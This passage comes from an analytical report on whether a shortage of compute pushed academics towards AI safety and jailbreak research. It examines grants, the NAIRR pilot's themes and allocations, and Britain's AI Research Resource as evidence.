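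The four histories overlap too much to count as four independent pieces of evidence. Wong links Carnegie Mellon to Penn, Zou links Berkeley to Carnegie Mellon, and Robey also moved from Penn to Carnegie Mellon. In a field this small, a few advisers and their students can spread a subject among several universities, regardless of what hardware each one owns. Still, the three robustness groups were attacking and defending models before they lost the ability to compete with companies, so prior expertise explains their choice of subject better than a shortage of compute does.

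These four groups may not be typical of the field, since many of the authors Movva and colleagues counted in 2023 were newcomers. A group that built translation systems or parsers in the 2010s and now tests chatbots would be much better evidence for the scarcity explanation than any of these four.

### Grants, credits and the need to publish

Grants may have kept three of these groups working on safety or steered them towards language models, whatever they believed, but the money came too late to explain why they began. In 2021 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, awarded Kolter, Song and Wagner $330,000 each over three years to study attacks on machine learning and defences against them. All three had already been doing this research for at least four years. Each grant came to $110,000 a year, enough for perhaps one or two doctoral students but not for a serious cluster.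 Bau's 2022 paper lists an alignment grant from the same funder alongside money from DARPA, the US military's research agency, which had paid for his earlier work on explaining neural networks.

Grants may better explain the choices of people who arrived later. In 2023 the National Science Foundation and Open Philanthropy announced a $10.9 million partnership to fund research on the safety of learning systems. That December OpenAI offered $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million. No comparable fund would have paid an academic to pre-train a competitor to GPT-4. Togelius and Yannakakis compare changing one's research because of the companies to changing it to suit a funding agency, which they note at least pays for some students.

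Companies' free credits are small by comparison. OpenAI's programme for outside researchers has offered up to $1,000 in credits for its models, enough for a modest evaluation but a small fraction of the HELM team's bill. The credits favour studying a company's model a little over working without one, but they go to people who already want to study one.

The need to publish probably matters more, though it is the hardest of these causes to measure. In 2016, before the rush to language models, one of Work's interviewees found corporate pressure on research milder than the academic pressure to produce the next paper. By 2024, papers on foundation models made up about a third of the conference programmes that Hao and colleagues examined, so any student could see that such work was being accepted. The New York Times covered the attack paper from Carnegie Mellon within days of its release, and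 papers on parsing very rarely get that kind of attention.

These incentives also apply to a student with plenty of GPUs. If she chooses jailbreaks because one person can finish the experiments in a few months, appear as first author and have a good chance of being noticed, she would make the same choice even if her university tripled its cluster. To separate this motive from a shortage of compute, a researcher would have to compare students who face the same job market at universities with different amounts of compute.

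## The National AI Research Resource as a test of the claim

A programme that gives researchers GPUs is the closest thing to an experiment on the scarcity explanation, because it changes how much compute a group has while leaving its people, expertise and job market largely unchanged. If scarcity drove the choice of subject, recipients should move back towards training models.

The United States has run such a programme since January 2024, when the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the White House science office launched a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). The NAIRR Task Force (2023), which planned the resource, wanted it to "cultivate AI innovation and advance trustworthy AI", so safety was one of its purposes before researchers received any compute.

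### What the pilot supplies, and to whom

At first, most of the pilot's computing came from machines that federal agencies already funded. CSET counted six systems in the spring of 2024 and estimated that their combined power equalled about 5,000 H100s. Summit, an ageing supercomputer due to close that October, accounted for 87.5% of this. The other five systems amounted to about 600 H100s, and only part of the computing time on most of the six was available to the pilot. CSET estimated that 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP was set aside for AI projects, enough to train GPT-3.5 once if every chip ran at its full rated speed, which almost never happens.

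NSF has since made several hardware purchases for the pilot, including one of $5.3 million that covered 136 H100s, storage and two years of running costs at the San Diego Supercomputer Center (Johnson, *Investing in the Future of Research*). By September 2025 the pilot could draw on five systems with a total of 1,360 H100 and Grace Hopper chips (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025, *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*). Researchers outside the pilot also use some of these systems.

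Michael and Middelkoop list Microsoft, IBM and a smaller firm, Voltage Park, as suppliers of cloud computing to the pilot, and report that Amazon, Google and Nvidia had paused their contributions. OpenAI and Anthropic provide access to their models. Credits for a finished model can pay for evaluations but not for pre-training, so the pilot makes training cheaper for some groups and testing cheaper for others, which complicates the experiment.

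A researcher at a US institution applies with a proposal of up to three pages, describing the project's purpose and the number of GPU-hours it needs. At least two reviewers read it, and a committee with a member from each supplier matches the successful projects to machines. Applicants get a decision within three months, and those who succeed must use the computing within a year. A smaller start-up award lasts up to three months and takes two weeks to approve.

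Two of the rules make it hard for a group to change subject. The pilot gives out no money for research, and the NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* tell applicants to have other funding already. Most recipients will therefore have a grant for a particular subject and spend their GPU-hours on it. Michael and Middelkoop also warn that proposals fail when the team can't show that it is ready to work at the scale it requests, ideally through similar experience. A group that last trained a language model in 2019 and has tested chatbots ever since may well want to train again but would have trouble proving that it could.

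### How far an allocation goes

The pilot sets no upper limit on requests, and its awards vary widely. New York University's Tandon School of Engineering reported a first-round award of 50,000 GPU-hours on Delta, a machine in Illinois, to Chinmay Hegde for research on vision models. The University of Utah reported another, of 20,000 hours on the same machine, to Vivek Srikumar, who tests ways of compressing language models. Michael and Middelkoop's example of an excellent request asks for 50,000 GPU-hours, plus 25,000 hours on another kind of AI chip, for about 200 short training runs.

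The 7-billion-parameter model costed earlier would take about 190,000 hours on A100s or 59,000 on H100s, at 40% of their maximum speed.

| Computing | Amount | Number of times it could pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Utah's allocation | 20,000 hours | 0.1 |
| New York University's allocation | 50,000 GPU-hours | 0.26 |
| Delta and its newer partner, DeltaAI, for all pilot projects, each year | 2.6 million A100-hours | 14 |
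| Voltage Park's contribution | 1 million H100-hours | 17 |

The table treats both allocations as A100-hours, which is generous because half of the GPUs Delta offers the pilot are slower A40s. Johnson gives the yearly figure for Delta and DeltaAI, and Voltage Park gives its own in *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources*. Training even this small model once would take almost four awards of 50,000 GPU-hours.

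It could still support a lot of other training. Over the six months that first-round projects had, 50,000 GPU-hours would keep 11 GPUs running continuously, nearly three times as many as the typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use. By their timings, doubled to allow for delays, reproducing the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model takes about 30,000 A100-hours and reproducing RoBERTa takes about 19,000. Hegde's award would have covered Pythia and Srikumar's would just have covered RoBERTa, so one allocation would have been enough for a group that wanted to go back to training language models of moderate size.

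### Relief that came with a theme

The pilot grew out of President Biden's executive order on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, as Vanderbilt University (2024) explained when one of its teams won an early award. Its first call for proposals, which closed on 1 March 2024, had the same theme. The NAIRR Pilot asked above all for projects with aims such as these:

- testing, evaluating and validating AI systems
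- making models more accurate and reliable while controlling bias
- making models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
- making models less vulnerable to attack
- assuring that models respect society's values and meet safety guarantees

The first review criterion listed was fit with the theme. Projects in health care, the environment, education or any other field could also apply, but reviewers would consider them only "secondarily".

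The theme covers nearly the same subjects that academics supposedly chose because they were short of compute. A recipient who kept attacking models after getting the GPUs may have preferred that research, or may have been doing what she had promised in exchange for them. The theme therefore confounds the test, because the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

The call's safety theme may also have led some researchers to switch to safety research. *Broadening Access to AI Resources Through NAIRR Pilot* (Antypas, 2024) reports that NSF received more than 150 requests and supported 35. Antypas, who led NSF's computing office, quotes one researcher as saying "We barely have enough to train the smallest models." A researcher in that position who read the call had good reason to describe her next project as safety research, or to think of a project that was. Scarcity would then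 have moved her towards safety, but only because NSF had tied the compute it offered to safety. The Center for AI Safety's GPU loans have the same effect.

The first-round rules favoured safety research, so recipients who stayed with it provide almost no evidence against the scarcity explanation. If recipients had given up safety research to train models despite those rules, that would have been strong evidence for the explanation.

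NSF soon broadened the theme. A new call opened on 6 May 2024, the day NSF announced the first 35 projects. According to *NAIRR Program*, a page from ALCF, the federal computing centre at Argonne National Laboratory, the call had 13 focus areas, only one of which was research on AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. Another was creating open-source foundation models for specific applications. Awards also lengthened from six months to twelve. In Michael and Middelkoop's September 2025 list, interpretability, security and trust shared an item with scientific discovery, while open-source models and tools had a separate item.

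From May 2024, a group that wanted to train a model could say so with little penalty. The great majority of recipients entered under these looser rules, so their choices are better evidence than those of the first 35.

### What recipients do with the computing

Even in the first round, the safety theme evidently did not exclude researchers with other interests. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) mentions detecting deepfakes, AI safety and medical diagnosis. FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects* adds the identification of farm pests and a model for aquatic science. Three projects went to Argonne's experimental AI machines and covered large simulations, climate research and trustworthy AI for science, according to ALCF's *Argonne to support new AI for science projects*.

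The pilot publishes each project's title, abstract and lead researcher. NSF's summary of the allocations (Antypas, 2025, *Overview of NSF’s Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure*) divides them by field of science, which is of little help here because a computer scientist who trains language models and one who attacks them probably fall in the same field. Eleven projects that NSF or the recipients' universities have described give a rough idea of the mix of research. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes five of them, and the University of California, San Francisco (2024) and Florida Atlantic University's *Dr. Ahmed Imteaj Awarded NSF NAIRR Pilot Grant* describe one each.

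| Recipient | Project | Kind of research | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iowa State | Training a model to recognise pests, weeds and plant diseases | Training, for agriculture | NSF |
| UC San Diego | Developing a model to plan treatment of cervical cancer | Training, for medicine | NSF |
| UCSF | Pre-training a Mamba model on clinical notes | Training, for medicine | UCSF |
| Carnegie Mellon | Locating wildfires and their smoke with several drones | Other science | Antypas |
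| Utah | Testing the accuracy and robustness of compressed language models | Evaluation | Antypas |
| Cornell | Training models to untie knots in a simulation, and testing them | Evaluation | NSF |
| Louisiana at Lafayette | Testing whether AI coding assistants can be made to insert malicious code | Attacks | NSF |
| Washington | Whether removing a planted fault from a model depends on its pre-training | Robustness | Antypas |
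| Florida Atlantic | Testing models against jailbreaks and factual errors, and retraining them | Robustness | Florida Atlantic University |
| Northeastern | Giving outside researchers access to the internals of large models (NDIF) | Interpretability | NSF |
| Vanderbilt | Altering patient data so that nobody can train a model on it without permission | Privacy | Vanderbilt University |

Six of the eleven projects evaluate, attack, defend or interpret models, or seven if privacy counts as safety. Three train models for medicine or agriculture. Press offices chose these projects because they make good stories, so the share of safety-related work among the more than 800 projects is probably lower. As a baseline, the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* estimates from a random sample of NSF computing grants from 2018 to 2022 that 10% to 15% of the money for AI went to trustworthy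 AI, a category that includes interpretability, robustness, privacy and fairness. A share between that baseline and about half seems a reasonable guess for the pilot, but a firmer estimate would require a count of the abstracts.

The earlier work of the researchers who train models matters more than their share of the projects. The three training projects in the table come from people who use AI in medicine and agriculture. If the scarcity explanation is right, there should also be language researchers who gave up building models, tested chatbots for a few years and went back to building when they got GPUs. The published examples include no obvious case. That counts against the explanation a little, although a sample of eleven projects out of 800 could easily miss such researchers.

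Two of the projects combine training with evaluation or safety research, as the Carnegie Mellon group did when it pre-trained a model on filtered text. The Cornell group trained models to test them, and the Florida Atlantic group retrains models to make them harder to attack.

Companies also have some influence over what researchers study. By the end of March 2025, 172 projects had used resources from industry and 266 had used federal ones, with some overlap. In a newer scheme, called deep partnerships, companies collaborate closely with a few groups. Red Hat Research's *NSF NAIRR Deep Partnership Program Projects* introduces eight that worked with IBM and Red Hat until June 2026. Of those working on software development, one merges specialised models that write code and another evaluates language models for testing software. Both subjects are useful to a company that sells software and need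 less compute than training a model from scratch.

Comparing the later papers of the first call's 35 recipients with those of the more than 115 applicants it turned away would be a proper test of what the GPUs changed. Both groups wanted compute at the same time, and most had proposed the same kinds of research. Only NSF knows who the unsuccessful applicants were, and it would have to account for reviewers having picked the stronger proposals. The May 2024 call allows another comparison, because groups that applied after that date faced the same shortage without the safety theme.

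### Money for coordination and money for machines

Antypas reported more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects for the pilot by April 2025, and NSF counted over 800 supported projects by September 2026. The approval rate was much higher than in the first round, so a good proposal now has a fair chance of approval.

In the same month, NSF announced a permanent operations centre. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, for $35 million over five years. Staff will build a single website for applicants, help users, run training and coordinate the agencies and companies that supply the resources. None of these duties involves buying GPUs. At the price NSF paid for the San Diego expansion, $35 million would have bought about 900 H100s and run them for two years. GPUs are of little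 use to a group that can't work out how to apply for them, so this isn't a criticism of the centre, but the funding doesn't mean that any group has more compute than before.

The regional hubs are harder to classify. NSF announced this $100 million programme on 4 August 2026, for partnerships between state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropists. The money is meant to expand access to compute and data and to train a technical workforce, so only part of it will be spent on GPUs. The full amount would pay for about a fifth of Grok 4's training run. NSF presents the hubs as a way to speed up scientific discovery across disciplines, and groups that use AI to study proteins or storms will probably benefit more than groups that study language models.

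The largest sum for machines goes to NSF's Leadership-Class Computing Facility at the University of Texas at Austin, which includes the new Horizon supercomputer. Its total funding is about $457 million, according to Antypas's 2025 slides. It is meant to serve NAIRR users, but also every other scientist who runs large simulations. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (June 2025) noted that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded NAIRR itself.

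### Britain's larger machine

Britain is a useful comparison because it has concentrated its hardware. Its AI Research Resource began with two supercomputers, Dawn at Cambridge and Isambard-AI at Bristol. The UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) lists 5,444 H100s for Isambard-AI, about four times as many chips of that class as the NAIRR pilot listed for its five newest systems. At 40% of its maximum speed, the whole machine could pre-train the 7-billion-parameter model in about 11 hours.

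The consultancy London Economics evaluated the resource for the government. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) summarises its findings. 43 universities ran 414 projects, and about two-fifths of all users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. Most users thought the benefits outweighed the trouble of applying. These findings do not show whether anyone changed research subject.

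The consultants found that the machines had enough capacity to meet demand in the period they studied. This is weak evidence against the claim that scarcity stopped British academics from training language models. If they had been waiting for years to train them again, they would probably have filled two of the world's most powerful supercomputers immediately. The evidence is weak because applicants tend to ask for what they think they can get, and the government's 2025 call favoured short projects in named priority areas. Demand has also begun to strain the system since the government started allocating time to start-ups.

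A separate study for the government by the consultancy Technopolis used five years of publication records to find where academics were mentioning AI more often. Mentions grew most in the arts and humanities, by more than 200%. The growth was from a small base, and academics who write about AI do not necessarily use GPUs, but it suggests that much of the new demand for public computing will come from people who never trained language models and so had no such work to give up.

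Empire AI, the computer that New York's universities share, may not be a neutral test either. According to NYU Tandon, its backers link it to research that serves the public interest. That condition is reasonable for public money, but it favours some subjects over others.

### Whether the awards are too small to matter

Early in the pilot, Frank Lucas, who chaired the House science committee, asked how NAIRR could keep up with the rising cost of training advanced models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered that it should reserve part of its resources for "a small number of big-ticket projects each year", according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). CSET likewise concluded that the pilot could train some large models, but only a few times a year and only by giving up most other projects. Antypas suggested in 2025 slides that groups may need to form consortia for the largest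 runs. On this view, 50,000 GPU-hours can't change what anyone studies, because they don't restore academics' ability to train advanced models.

Defenders can reply that the pilot was not set up to train frontier models. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024) lists the pilot's goals as demonstrating the idea, spurring innovation, widening the range of people in the field, improving capacity and advancing safe and trustworthy AI. CSET adds that public computing can support research that companies neglect, and using it to duplicate a commercial chatbot at slightly lower quality would be a poor choice.

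The reply is a reasonable defense of the pilot, but it doesn't make the pilot a good test. If the awards are too small for what academics wanted to do, we can learn little from their failure to return to training. Whether an award is too small depends on why a group stopped building models. One group may have stopped because it could no longer afford the GPUs to train a model of any interesting size. A single allocation would help that group, since it is enough to train models like the ones academics built before GPT-3. Another group may have stopped because only the very best models attracted attention, and it would need a company's budget to return.

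The distinction affects the strong form of the claim. If most academics were in the second position, the problem was how much more compute companies had, not an absolute lack of it, and even a tenfold increase in NAIRR would do little to change the choice of subject. But many academics keep publishing on small models, which suggests that the first position is common too.

The length of a NAIRR award matters as much as its size, because building models takes the continuous access to computing that Togelius and Yannakakis described. A standard award lasts one year, but a professor choosing a subject for a new doctoral student has to plan for about five. A researcher can hold several NAIRR projects at once or apply for more, but each proposal has to go through review.
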